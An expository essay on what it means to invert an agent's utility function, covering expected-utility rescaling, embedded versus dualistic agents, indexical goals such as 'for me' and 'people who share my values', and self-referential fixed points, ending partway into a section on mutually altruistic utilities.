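# What it means to invert an agent's utility function when the agent is part of the world it values

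## What negating a utility function does, and two pictures of the agent

In decision theory, a utility function represents what an agent wants as numbers. Inverting the function flips the sign of every number. What does the agent want then?

For some goals, the effect of negating the utility function is obvious. An agent that wanted a forest to survive now wants it gone. The effect is harder to work out when the goal refers to the agent itself, and researchers in decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it takes to have beliefs and goals and to act on them) have met this difficulty in several forms. Little of the difficulty comes from the arithmetic, which is short but has a few surprising results.

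### Preferences, lotteries and numbers

Utility is defined in terms of preference. An agent weakly prefers B to A when it finds B at least as good as A. If it also finds A at least as good as B, it is indifferent between them; otherwise it strictly prefers B. These are the standard definitions, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. Preferences form a single order if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. If preferences meet both requirements and the list of options is finite, each option can be given a number so that better options get higher numbers.

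Those numbers carry the order and nothing else, which is too little for choices that involve risk. A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 which agents choose as this formula prescribes. Besides completeness and transitivity, they required continuity and independence. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, it remains so after both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a function u that assigns numbers to outcomes so that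 the agent ranks lotteries by their expected u. This function is called the agent's utility function.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how to assign utilities. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 3/4, and if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4.

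Many people violate independence in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, and they don't seem irrational for doing so. Someone whose preferences violate any of the conditions has no utility function of this kind to invert, so talk of inverting a person's utility function already involves some idealising.

The two scales for the holidays describe the same traveller, because the second is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1. In general, replacing u with a·u + b changes the expected utility of every lottery from EU(L) to a·EU(L) + b, since the probabilities in a lottery sum to one. The gap between any two lotteries becomes a times the old gap, because b cancels. As long as a is positive, every gap keeps its sign and the agent chooses as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this with converting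 Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. An agent that learns from reward and can die is an exception, since adding a constant to every reward can change what it does.

### Multiplying by minus one

The rescaling rule requires a to be positive. If a is zero, every gap becomes zero and the agent is indifferent between all options. If a is −1, every gap changes sign, so where the agent strictly preferred B to A, it now strictly prefers A to B. A gap of zero stays zero, so the agent is still indifferent wherever it was before.

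Negating any permitted rescaling of u gives the same inverted agent. The negation of a·u + b is a·(−u) − b, which is a permitted rescaling of −u and so represents the same preferences.

Because b can be chosen freely, the scale has no natural zero, so a positive number does not mark an outcome as good, nor a negative one as bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an option has no absolute utility without further assumptions. Negation therefore swaps better and worse, but it does not swap good and bad in any absolute sense, because the numbers don't represent them.

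In the forest example, saving the whole forest is worth 10 to an agent, saving half is worth 4, and losing it all is worth 0. A risky plan has an even chance of saving everything or losing everything, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

| Option | Expected U | Rank under U | Expected −U | Rank under −U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save all of it | 10 | 1 | −10 | 4 |
| Risky plan | 5 | 2 | −5 | 3 |
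| Save half for certain | 4 | 3 | −4 | 2 |
| Lose all of it | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Negating the utility function reverses the agent's preferences over gambles as well as sure outcomes. If the risky plan saves everything with probability p, it is worth 10p to the original agent. The original agent prefers this plan to saving half for certain when p is above 0.4, and the inverted agent prefers it when p is below 0.4. At exactly 0.4, both are indifferent.

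Reversing the order of the sure outcomes without fixing their numerical values would not have been enough, because two agents who rank sure outcomes the same way can choose differently under risk. This example is adapted from *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility. A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She values getting wet at 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry at 5, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. A second walker ranks the outcomes in the same order but values them at 2, 4 and 8. For him, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he leaves it.

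Negating both utility functions makes both walkers rank getting wet first and staying dry with free hands last. But she leaves the umbrella (−4 beats −5) and he takes it (−4 beats −4.4). So "an agent that wants the opposite" is ambiguous if it means only an agent that reverses the ranking of sure outcomes, since many agents do that and they gamble differently. The agent with −U is the one that reverses the ranking of all lotteries.

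Negating a utility function also reverses the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose an agent's utility for money is the square root of the amount. It prefers 50 for certain (utility about 7.1) to an even chance of 100 or nothing (expected utility 5), although both pay 50 on average. The inverted agent prefers less money to more, but it also prefers the gamble to the certain 50, so it would be wrong to predict its choices by assuming that it is cautious and dislikes money.

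The inverted agent is still as rational as the original by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, because reversing every preference preserves all four of their conditions. Any two options are still comparable, and the order still has no cycles. If B lay between A and C, it still does, and the agent is still indifferent between B and the same lottery over A and C. Independence still holds because the preference between two options and the preference between their mixtures with a third both reverse.

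### When the best option disappears

An agent with utility function −U picks the option that the original agent ranked last. A finite menu always has a best and a worst option, but an infinite menu may have a best option and no worst one. For example, if U(x) = −x² over all real numbers, U is highest at x = 0, but −U = x² has no maximum because some other number always scores higher.

If x is the number of degrees by which a room is too warm or too cold, the original agent can achieve its goal by holding x at 0. The inverted agent always prefers a temperature further from the target, so whatever it does, something else would have been better, and expected utility theory has no recommendation for it. It needs an extra rule that negating the utility function doesn't supply, perhaps to stop when the score is high enough.

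Physical limits on x give −U a maximum, but they don't restore the symmetry between U and −U. If the heating and cooling can move the room by at most 10 degrees, −U has two equally good optima, −10 and 10, whereas U has only one. Limiting utility without limiting x would not be enough. With U(x) = −x²/(1 + x²), −U keeps rising towards 1 as x grows but never reaches it, so there is still no best x.

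Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes can have infinite expected utility, which leaves some plans tied. In the St. Petersburg game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a letter of 1713, a fair coin is tossed until it comes up heads, and the game pays 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. Each toss contributes 1 to the expected payment, so the total is infinite. Suppose the game moves the room temperature so that x² equals 2ⁿ. The original agent, with U = −x², values the game at minus infinity and declines to play. The inverted agent values it at plus infinity, but it assigns the same value to any plan with some chance of the game, even one in a million, so expected utility cannot rank these plans. This doesn't conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which in the form above concerns finitely many outcomes. The original agent would face the same tie among plans with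 some chance of the game, but it can avoid them all as long as one safe option remains.

Time can produce the same asymmetry. In an argument about whether a utility function must be computable, the essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes an agent that gets 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. The agent can secure its best outcome by pushing the button on the first day. Negating its utility function makes the best outcome one where the button is never pushed. This optimum still exists, but there is no day on which the inverted agent has secured it.

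### The inverted agent as an opponent

If the original and the inverted agent are in the same world, their utilities add up to zero in every outcome, which game theorists call a zero-sum game. The two agents have nothing to trade, because each strictly opposes any change the other strictly wants. Both will accept a move from A to B only if A and B have the same expected U, since the original agent requires B's expected U to be at least as high as A's, and the inverted agent requires B's expected −U to be at least as high as A's.

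The original agent has to plan differently when an inverted agent can affect the outcome. When a fair coin decided whether the forest was saved or lost, the risky plan was worth 5, more than saving half the forest for certain. If the inverted agent decides instead, the forest is lost and the plan is worth 0. The original agent should then save half for certain, even though its utilities haven't changed.

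The two agents are completely opposed only if they also hold the same beliefs. Suppose the original agent thinks the risky plan has a 0.6 chance of success, and so values it at 6 against 4 for the certain half, while a rival with the utility function −U gives it a 0.2 chance, and so values it at −2 against −4. Both favour the risky plan, and each expects the other to be disappointed. An inverted agent that is otherwise unchanged shares the original's beliefs, so it opposes the original completely, but a rival that just happens to have the utility function −U may agree with the original about what to do.

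The sums are zero only because of the scales chosen. Multiplying the second agent's utilities by 3 leaves its preferences unchanged, but the sums are no longer zero. Nor does −U mean that the second agent hates the forest exactly as much as the first one loves it, because utilities that come from preferences over lotteries do not permit comparisons of strength between agents, at least without further assumptions. Whatever the scales, the two agents rank the same lotteries in opposite orders. This presupposes that they are ranking the same things. "The whole forest survives" describes the same state of affairs whoever says it, but "I survive" describes a different one for each speaker.

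### An agent outside its world and an agent inside it

Whether an agent's goal can refer to the agent itself depends in part on whether we picture the agent as outside its world or part of it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain the choice with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes in button presses and puts out pixels. His mind is big enough to hold the whole game, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

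Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve. She has no controller, and her choice of action is itself a fact about that world. She is smaller than her surroundings and cannot hold a complete model of them. She is made of the same kind of stuff as everything else, which is why she can reason about, rewrite and perhaps damage herself.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the standard formal model of an agent like Alexei. AIXI sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and rewards. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can generate, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". Others call them Cartesian, after Descartes's division between mind and matter, because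 they stand outside their environment and are connected to it only by inputs and outputs. An embedded agent, such as Emmy, is a physical part of the world it reasons about and acts on.

Negation is harmless for Alexei. If his utility function is about what happens in the game, then after negation he plays to lose, and everything above about gambles, missing optima and opponents applies to him. No part of the game refers to what Alexei wants, so changing what he wants leaves the list of outcomes the same and only reverses the sign of each outcome's utility.

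Emmy faces a problem even before her utility function is negated. The textbook set-up divides a decision into acts, which are up to the agent, and states of the world, which are not, and it works most smoothly when the two are independent. But Emmy's own choice is part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant use a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill to illustrate what can go wrong. Suppose Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the five. To find out what the ten is worth to her, she might ask how probable each result is given that she takes the ten. That conditional probability is a ratio whose denominator is the probability that she takes the ten, which is zero. She gets 0/0, so the option's value is undefined. The world may also contain copies of her that run the same program and have the same experiences, and then it is unclear whether she is choosing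 for one body or several.

Any theory of embedded choice faces these difficulties, for U as much as for −U. Negation adds one about what the outcomes contain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary authors count any fact about the decision-maker's situation that matters to her as part of an outcome. For Emmy, such facts can include whether she is alive, what she is like, how other people feel about her and what her goals are.

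One could try to avoid the problem by describing each possible world completely from the outside, including Emmy, and assigning each description a number. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes this as utility from what the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the "view from nowhere", and argues for an alternative due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. In their framework, the agent assigns utilities directly to events it can think about, from its own point of view, and no complete worlds need to exist. These utilities only have to be consistent with each other: when A and B can't both happen, the utility of "A or B" must be the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A reviewer of the essay agreed that choosing what utility should be about is a real problem, but doubted that the framework does more than hint at a solution.

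Multiplying by minus one works in both formats, because the negated numbers still average correctly over events and each complete world still gets one number. But neither format determines what the descriptions of outcomes contain or how to read them, so we have to decide that first. If an outcome includes the fact that Emmy has certain goals, then flipping her goals changes both that fact and the standard by which she ranks outcomes. If it includes the word "I", we have to specify whether the word refers to Emmy as she was or to the agent that now holds the negated function.

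So negating a utility function raises further questions only when the outcomes it covers include the evaluator. If Emmy wants people like her to thrive, whom does she want to suffer after the flip? If her happiness depends on a friend's and the friend's depends on hers, does a sign change in one of them feed back to her and reverse again? Can a goal that refers to itself be negated at all, and if so, in only one way? Some of what she does, such as taking revenge, may come from how she makes decisions rather than what she values, and then it is unclear whether the flip should affect it. She is also made of parts, and negating her reward signal need not have the same effect as negating her perceptions or the step that picks an action. And if she can die, what value does the negated function assign to a future after her death?

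## Goals that mention the agent: "for me" and "people like me"

Many ordinary goals contain the word "me". Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on, may want to gain resources for herself or want people who share her values to do well. Who these goals refer to can change when they pass to another agent or when Emmy's values change, and the negated goals change too.

### One program, two utility functions

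Suppose Emmy runs a program whose goal is "gain resources for me", and Cora, an exact copy of Emmy, runs the same program in the same world. Each tries to move resources to herself. If optimising a utility function means pushing the world towards states the function scores higher, then Emmy and Cora are optimising different utility functions even though their source code is identical. Two agents that learn from reward are an even simpler case, since each works for its own reward signal and the two signals are physically separate.

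This looks like a paradox only if the goal in the code is already a utility function, and it isn't one. "Maximise the resources that I control" assigns no number to a state of the world until "I" refers to somebody. What the code contains is a function with two inputs, an agent i and a world w:

G(i, w) = the resources that agent i controls in world w

Setting i to Emmy gives one utility function, and setting it to Cora gives another. A programming language's type system would catch the mistake of using G as a function of worlds alone, because the input i is missing. But it couldn't determine whether i should be Emmy or Cora.

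If Emmy keeps the negated goal, it makes no difference whether someone fills in "me" before or after negating it, because "me" refers to Emmy either way. The order matters if Cora receives the negated goal. If someone replaces "me" with "Emmy" before negating G, Cora will want Emmy to control as little as possible. If someone negates G first and Cora then fills in herself, she will want to control as little as possible. The table shows both versions when there are 10 units of resources, which the agents can divide or destroy.

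| Outcome | Emmy, original goal | Cora, original goal | Cora, negated, "me" is Emmy | Cora, negated, "me" is Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmy 10, Cora 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 5 each | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Emmy 0, Cora 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| All 10 destroyed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If "me" in Cora's goal still refers to Emmy, the two are zero-sum opponents. If it refers to Cora instead, she is perfectly happy with Emmy's favorite outcome.

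If nobody can destroy resources, Cora's share is always 10 minus Emmy's, so wanting Cora's share to be small is the same as wanting Emmy's to be large. In symbols, −G(Cora, w) = G(Emmy, w) − 10, which is Emmy's original utility function minus a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change preferences, so negation has turned a rival into a perfect ally. Similarly, −G(Emmy, w) = G(Cora, w) − 10, so filling in Emmy before negating gives Cora the same preferences she started with.

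### Why a full description of the world leaves "me" open

Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. In *The problem of the essential indexical*, Perry (1979) argued that descriptions cannot replace some indexicals, and that these have a special connection to action. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker each time Perry went round the counter, and he eventually realised that he was the shopper. Cohen (2008) points out in *Perry* that he had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, yet had kept walking. In *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, Sider asks which of Perry's beliefs changed when he realised this, since something must have changed to make him stop.

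Two negated goals that should be equivalent can also lead to different actions. Wanting Emmy to be poor and wanting to be poor herself would normally lead Emmy to do the same things. But suppose she has lost her memory and doesn't know that she is Emmy. If she only wants Emmy to be poor, she will look for Emmy and leave her own purse alone, whereas if she wants to be poor herself, she will empty it.

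Some philosophers have since dismissed the subject of essential indexicals as an illusion. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that some exist, at least in the sense he originally meant. Negating a goal doesn't depend much on who is right. It is enough that G takes the agent as an input and that changing the agent can change the result.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argued that someone can have perfect knowledge of the world and still not know who he is in it. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of them he is. Similarly, someone can want a particular world without wanting to be anyone in particular in it. Both gods want to live in exactly the world they live in, but neither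 cares much which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire without wanting a different world.

So a function that assigns one number to each complete world, seen from outside, cannot represent this extra desire. Lewis took a remedy from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had considered a cat running from a dog and trying to reach a roof. If a possible world contains one cat like him safe on a roof like his and another in the dog's jaws, it is unclear whether he wants that world or fears it. Quine suggested marking a place in each world, so that the cat wants worlds with the mark on a safe cat and fears worlds with the mark on a caught one. Lewis calls these centred worlds, and notes that one could just as well mark an inhabitant instead of a place. The function G does this, assigning a number to a world together with one marked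 agent.

According to Lewis, very little changes in decision theory if centred worlds replace worlds. Negation therefore works as before. In his example of a decision, Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac borrowed from Perry, is lost in a library. He has worked out that he is either at Stanford, where the way out is down, or in the Widener library, where it is up, and that there is a lost amnesiac in each. Lewis lists eight cases, which differ in who Lingens is and which way each amnesiac goes, but they involve only four kinds of world. For example, if both amnesiacs go down, the case is good for Lingens if he is the one at Stanford and bad if he is the one in Widener, although the world is the same.

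If Lingens's goal is negated, he wants to stay lost, and the good and bad outcomes swap in all eight cases. If he thinks he is more likely to be in Stanford than in Widener, he would have gone down under the original goal, but now he goes up. Negating the goal doesn't make it any harder for him to tell what "I" means, because he is the marked inhabitant both before and after.

Lewis and Perry also disagreed about what two people have in common when they think the same "I" thought, and their disagreement bears on where the minus sign belongs. A madman called Heimson believes that he is David Hume. Even if Heimson's head matches Hume's in every relevant way, Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. Lewis held that both men believe the same thing, that they have the property of being Hume, but only Hume has it. Perry held that they share a function that takes in the believer and returns a claim about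 that person, so the two claims differ. Lewis accepted that Perry's scheme works as well as his own but thought it unnecessarily complicated.

For goals, the shared function corresponds to G, and the separate claims to Emmy's and Cora's utility functions. Lewis wanted beliefs and desires to characterise states of the head, because those states explain what people do. By that standard Emmy and Cora want the same thing, and inverting a mind means negating G. Someone who wants an opponent for Emmy should instead negate her utility function over worlds. The abstract of *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015) warns that ascribing a property to oneself, as Lewis understands it, is a basic notion, not a case of ascribing the property to a person who happens to be oneself. So "I want to be poor" should not be shortened to "Emmy wants Emmy to be poor", as her loss of memory showed.

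### Fixed and descriptive readings

Goals can also pick people out by description, which creates a second ambiguity. Stephenson (2009) illustrates it with a man who lives upstairs and is the mayor's brother. Suppose Mary says she wants to meet the mayor's brother. She may mean the man upstairs in particular, and would still want to meet him if the mayor lost the next election. Or she may want to meet whoever is the mayor's brother, and would then want to meet somebody else after the election. Philosophers call the first reading de re, "about the thing", and the second de dicto, "about what is said". The names "fixed" and "descriptive" are easier to keep apart.

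"People who share my values" is a description that contains an indexical, "my". Lewis discusses a similar phrase, "mountain I live on top of", which picks out a mountain only relative to a speaker. On the fixed reading, "people who share my values" refers to one particular set of values or people, no matter who holds the goal later. On the descriptive reading, it refers to anyone who shares the values of whoever holds the goal at the time.

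The referent of "me" or "our" can change even when the utility function isn't negated. *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* raises the question of what happens when people copy values from humans to AIs and those values refer to whoever holds them. If humans want "our kind" to flourish, an AI that copies this goal with "our" fixed to mean humans wants humans to flourish, while an AI that takes "our" to include itself wants AIs to flourish.

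### People who share my values

Suppose Emmy wants people who share her values to thrive and people with different values to suffer. If someone flips her whole utility function, her values change, so the people who share them afterward are not the people who shared them before. The flipped goal seems to be that people who share her values should suffer and people who differ from her should thrive, but "her values" could mean the ones she had before the flip or the ones she has after it. This ambiguity arises even if the goal stays with Emmy and she knows who she is, whereas "for me" was ambiguous only if the goal moved to another agent or Emmy didn't know who she was.

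In an example population of five, Emmy, Ben and Cal are type A and want a forest to survive, while Dot and Eve are type B and want it gone. All five also want people who share their values to thrive and people who don't to suffer. For now, sharing someone's values means agreeing with them about the forest.

All five people follow the same rule, but filling in "my" gives opposite results for the two types. Emmy's utility is the value of the forest, plus the total welfare of type A people, minus the total welfare of type B people. Dot's utility has all three signs reversed. Dot is therefore already an inverted Emmy, even though they follow the same rule and that rule contains no minus sign.

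One plan gives Emmy, Ben and Cal one unit of welfare each, takes one unit each from Dot and Eve, and doesn't affect the forest. Emmy values it at 3 + 2 = 5, and Dot values it at −5. The table shows how Emmy values the plan after someone inverts her utility function, depending on what "people who share my values" refers to.

| What the phrase refers to | Forest | Emmy herself | Ben and Cal | Dot and Eve | Value of the plan |
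|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inversion | survive | thrive | thrive | suffer | 5 |
| Fixed: the people who shared her old values | gone | suffer | suffer | thrive | −5 |
| Fixed: anyone who holds her old values | gone | thrive | suffer | thrive | −3 |
| Descriptive: anyone who shares her new values | gone | suffer | thrive | suffer | 3 |

If the phrase refers to anyone who holds her old values, the inverted Emmy is an ordinary type B person. She wants the forest gone, type B people to thrive and type A people to suffer, and she counts herself as type B. Dot would give the same answers about everyone, including Emmy, so you couldn't tell from Emmy's goals that they came from flipping a sign.

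If the phrase refers to the particular people who used to agree with her, she is nearly the same, but she wants herself to suffer, since she was one of them. This difference comes from an ambiguity that was there before the negation. Emmy could have cared about Ben and Cal as individuals or about anyone who held type A values, and the two were equivalent while nobody changed sides. The inversion makes Emmy change sides, and she is part of the population she cares about. Her change of sides also explains why one of the fixed readings gives −3 rather than −5. A type A person who saw Emmy go over to type B would value the plan at 3 rather than 5, since one of its beneficiaries would now be an enemy.

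On the descriptive reading, inversion doesn't change what Emmy wants for the other four. She now wants the forest gone, as Dot and Eve do, but the inverted rule makes her want the people she agrees with to suffer. These two reversals cancel, so she still wants Ben and Cal to thrive and Dot and Eve to suffer. But she now wants to suffer herself. Everyone shares their own values, so anyone who follows this rule wants to suffer, whatever else they want.

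These readings lead to different results if the five people vote on the plan, which originally passes three to two. On either fixed reading, Emmy changes her vote and the plan fails by the same margin. On the descriptive reading, she votes for it again and it passes, even though she now has the opposite view of the forest.

If someone inverts all five people at once, and the phrase refers to whoever holds the old values, Emmy, Ben and Cal become type B, and Dot and Eve become type A. Emmy now wants type B people to thrive, but those are now Emmy, Ben and Cal, so she values the plan at 5 again. Every sign in each person's utility function has changed, yet all five have the same friends and enemies as before and have changed their minds only about the forest.

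### When the goal is one of the values it compares

In the forest example, Emmy's view of the forest determines her type, and her type determines whom she favours. Whom she favours has no effect on her type. But her favouritism is also one of her values, perhaps a major one. If it counts towards whether people share her values, the descriptive reading becomes circular, because whom she favours depends on who shares her values, which depends partly on whom she favours.

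Removing the forest from the example isolates the loop. The two types now differ only in that type A people want type A to thrive and type B to suffer, while type B people want the reverse. Either type can consistently follow the original rule, that people who share my values should thrive. A type A person who follows it favours type A and so remains type A. The same is true of type B, so the rule keeps people as they are without determining which type they are.

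Under the inverted rule, Emmy cannot consistently be either type. If she is type A, she wants people who share her values, type A people, to suffer and type B people to thrive. But that is what type B people want, so she is type B. The people who share her values are then type B, so she wants them to suffer and type A people to thrive, which makes her type A.

One can read this as a failed definition, in which case the inverted Emmy has no goal for the phrase to describe, or as a process in which Emmy looks at her own values from time to time and applies the rule to what she finds. In the second reading, she has a definite goal at every moment, but it changes each time she looks. The first look makes her type B and the second changes her back, so her final goal depends on whether she looks an odd or even number of times. Since the other four people are evenly split, her vote decides whether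 the plan goes ahead. She would pay a small fee to change her vote each time she looks, so after two looks she would have paid twice to return to her original vote.

The fixed reading doesn't have this problem. "Type A people should suffer" doesn't refer to whoever holds the goal, so Emmy can adopt it, become type B, and stay that way.

If people can fall between the two types, the inverted rule does have a consistent answer. Let t measure how strongly a person favours type A over type B, from 1 for a full supporter of type A to −1 for a full supporter of type B, and also how far the person shares type A's values. The original rule then requires t = t, which is true for every value from −1 to 1. The inverted rule requires t = −t, so its only consistent holder has t = 0 and doesn't care whether type A or type B people thrive.

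A value that a rule leaves unchanged, such as t = 0 here, is a fixed point. The existence of a fixed point doesn't mean that Emmy would reach it. If she starts at 1 and applies the inverted rule repeatedly, she alternates between −1 and 1 and never reaches 0. The fixed point also depends on how we measure agreement. On this scale, someone at 0 agrees with nobody in particular, even though a second person at 0 would have exactly the same values. If the rule counted that match as agreement, each of them would want the other to suffer.

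Bringing the forest back shows how much of the difficulty comes from the loop. Suppose that views about the forest make up a share s of what counts as agreement with type A, and whom one favours makes up the rest. After the inversion, Emmy's view of the forest counts as −1, so her agreement with type A is −s + (1 − s)t. The inverted rule makes her favour type A to the opposite degree:

t = s − (1 − s)t, which gives t = s/(2 − s)

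If only the forest counts, s is 1 and t is 1, so Emmy still favours type A people, as in the table. If the forest counts for half, t is 1/3. If it doesn't count at all, t is 0. As long as s is above zero, applying the rule repeatedly leads to the same value of t. When s is 1/2, for example, t goes from 1 to 0, then to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8, and approaches 1/3. The fixed reading gives −1 for every value of s.

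So the descriptive reading fails completely only if the values people compare are all about whom they favour, which would be unusual. Most people also have values that don't mention who else holds them, such as a view about a forest, and even a small share of these gives the rule one answer. That answer may be surprising, though, because Emmy ends up mildly on the side of the people she now opposes in everything else.

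### Does it help to say "perceived"?

Perhaps the loop arises only because the goal refers to actual similarity. People act on what they perceive, so one could replace "people who share my values" with "people who seem to me to share my values". This would put the whole goal inside Emmy's head, where Lewis thought desires belonged.

Leaving the forest out again, let p be where Emmy thinks she stands on the scale from −1 to 1. The inverted rule then requires t = −p. If she formed her opinion of herself before the inversion and never revises it, p stays at 1 and t is −1. This removes the loop, and she steadily supports type B while believing that she supports type A.

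If she perceives herself accurately, p equals t, and the rule is t = −t again. If she notices changes in her values only after a delay, she still alternates, but more slowly. Adding the word "perceived" removes the loop only if she is wrong about her values or never examines them.

The rule works best when Emmy always takes herself for the opposite of what she is, so that p = −t. It then becomes t = t, and any value of t is stable. If she is type A, she thinks she is type B, wants type B people to suffer because they seem to be like her, and so remains type A.

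Uncertainty about oneself creates another difficulty. Suppose an agent knows the values of all five people but, like one of Lewis's gods, doesn't know which of them she is. If she thinks each is equally likely, she has a 3/5 chance of being type A and a 2/5 chance of being type B, so p = 1/5. The inverted rule then makes her slightly favour type B (t = −1/5). But if she notices this, she learns something about her own values and has to revise p.

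Another problem with defining the goal by perceived similarity is that it changes what the goal is about. Most people who want others to be happy want them to be happy, not just seem happy. If Emmy's goal were about perceived similarity, she could satisfy part of it by misjudging people. With the original goal, she would want to see people who were thriving as like her, and with the inverted goal, she would want to see them as different. Perceived similarity is a reasonable account of what goes into Emmy's decisions, but it isn't clear that it describes what she wants.

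### Which part gets the minus sign

Humans may have no utility function to invert, as Allais's pair of choices suggests. Reversing the brain's reinforcement mechanisms would probably kill the person quite soon, since hunger and pain would no longer guide them, rather than produce an interesting villain. This is a good reason not to treat the inverted Emmy as a prediction about anybody. The ambiguity remains, however, because it requires only a goal, a description of that goal that mentions the agent who holds it, and a change of sign. The alternation between type A and type B didn't use lotteries or expected utility. Lewis faced a similar objection, since real people make mistakes in logic that his account ignored. He suggested that readers could take him to be discussing "imaginary hyper-rational creatures" who might indirectly help us understand human attitudes.

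Stories about reversed characters usually flip a few recognisable motives and leave the many other drives unchanged. This raises the question of which level to negate. In the forest example, Emmy has a view about the forest and a rule about whom to favour, and someone could flip either or both. In the table below, sharing values again means agreeing about the forest, and the last column leaves out Emmy herself.

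| What changes sign | Forest | Whom she favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | survive | type A |
| Her view of the forest, with "my values" read descriptively | gone | type B |
| Her rule about people, with "my values" read descriptively | survive | type B |
| Both, with "my values" read descriptively | gone | type A |
| Both, with "my values" read as her old values | gone | type B |

Flipping only her view of the forest makes her an ordinary type B person, and so does flipping everything on the fixed reading. In the first case, she keeps the same rule about people but makes new friends because her own values have changed. In the second, the minus sign reverses her attitude to her old friends. Someone who met her afterwards couldn't tell which had happened unless her view of the forest later changed back. Her friends would then change with it in the first case but not in the second.

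Flipping only the rule produces someone who wants the forest to survive and wants everyone else who agrees with her to suffer. This combination is unpleasant but consistent. "The opposite of Emmy" could mean any of the four changed versions in the table, so we have to say which part of her is "opposite" before asking what she would do.

It also matters whether Emmy favours like-minded people for their own sake. Suppose she favours type A people only because they protect forests. Her utility function is then about the forest alone. Negating it gives an agent that wants the forest gone and has to work out afresh how to achieve that. Some of her habits will reverse, since she no longer gains anything from helping Ben and Cal to plant trees. Others will stay, such as saving money, which can buy land for felling as easily as for planting. She will favour type B people as long as they are useful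 for clearing forests, and she would favour Ben too if his carelessness were likely to cause forest fires. There is no loop or second reading, because "people who share my values" was never part of what she valued.

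## Two agents who care about each other's welfare

An agent's goal can also depend on the agent indirectly, through someone else. Suppose Emmy is happier when her friend Ben is happy, and Ben is happier when she is. If someone flips Emmy's goal, different things make her happy, so Ben wants different things for her, and his happiness still counts towards hers. Economists have long studied such systems, often to understand altruism within families and between generations, and we can use their equations to trace the effect of flipping a goal with a minus sign.

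### Solving for two utilities

*Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* contains a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. Suppose Emmy and Ben have the same tastes. Let x₁ and x₂ be the number of plates that Emmy and Ben eat, and u₁ and u₂ their utilities:

u₁ = x₁ + a·u₂

u₂ = x₂ + b·u₁

The number a is Emmy's regard for Ben, which is positive if she loves him and negative if she hates him. The number b is Ben's regard for Emmy. Neither cares directly about what the other eats. If Ben came to dislike spaghetti and Emmy loved him, she would stop wanting him to have any.

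These equations are rules rather than utility functions over outcomes. An outcome here is a number of plates for each person, and Emmy's rule needs Ben's utility before it can give a number. Substituting each rule into the other removes the utilities from the right-hand side:

u₁ = (x₁ + a·x₂)/(1 − ab)

u₂ = (x₂ + b·x₁)/(1 − ab)

If a and b are both 0.5, Emmy's solved utility function is u₁ = (4/3)(x₁ + 0.5·x₂). The 4/3 comes from the effect of each agent's utility on the other's. When Emmy eats a plate, her utility rises by 1, which raises Ben's by 1/2, which raises hers by another 1/4, and so on. Her total gain is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3.

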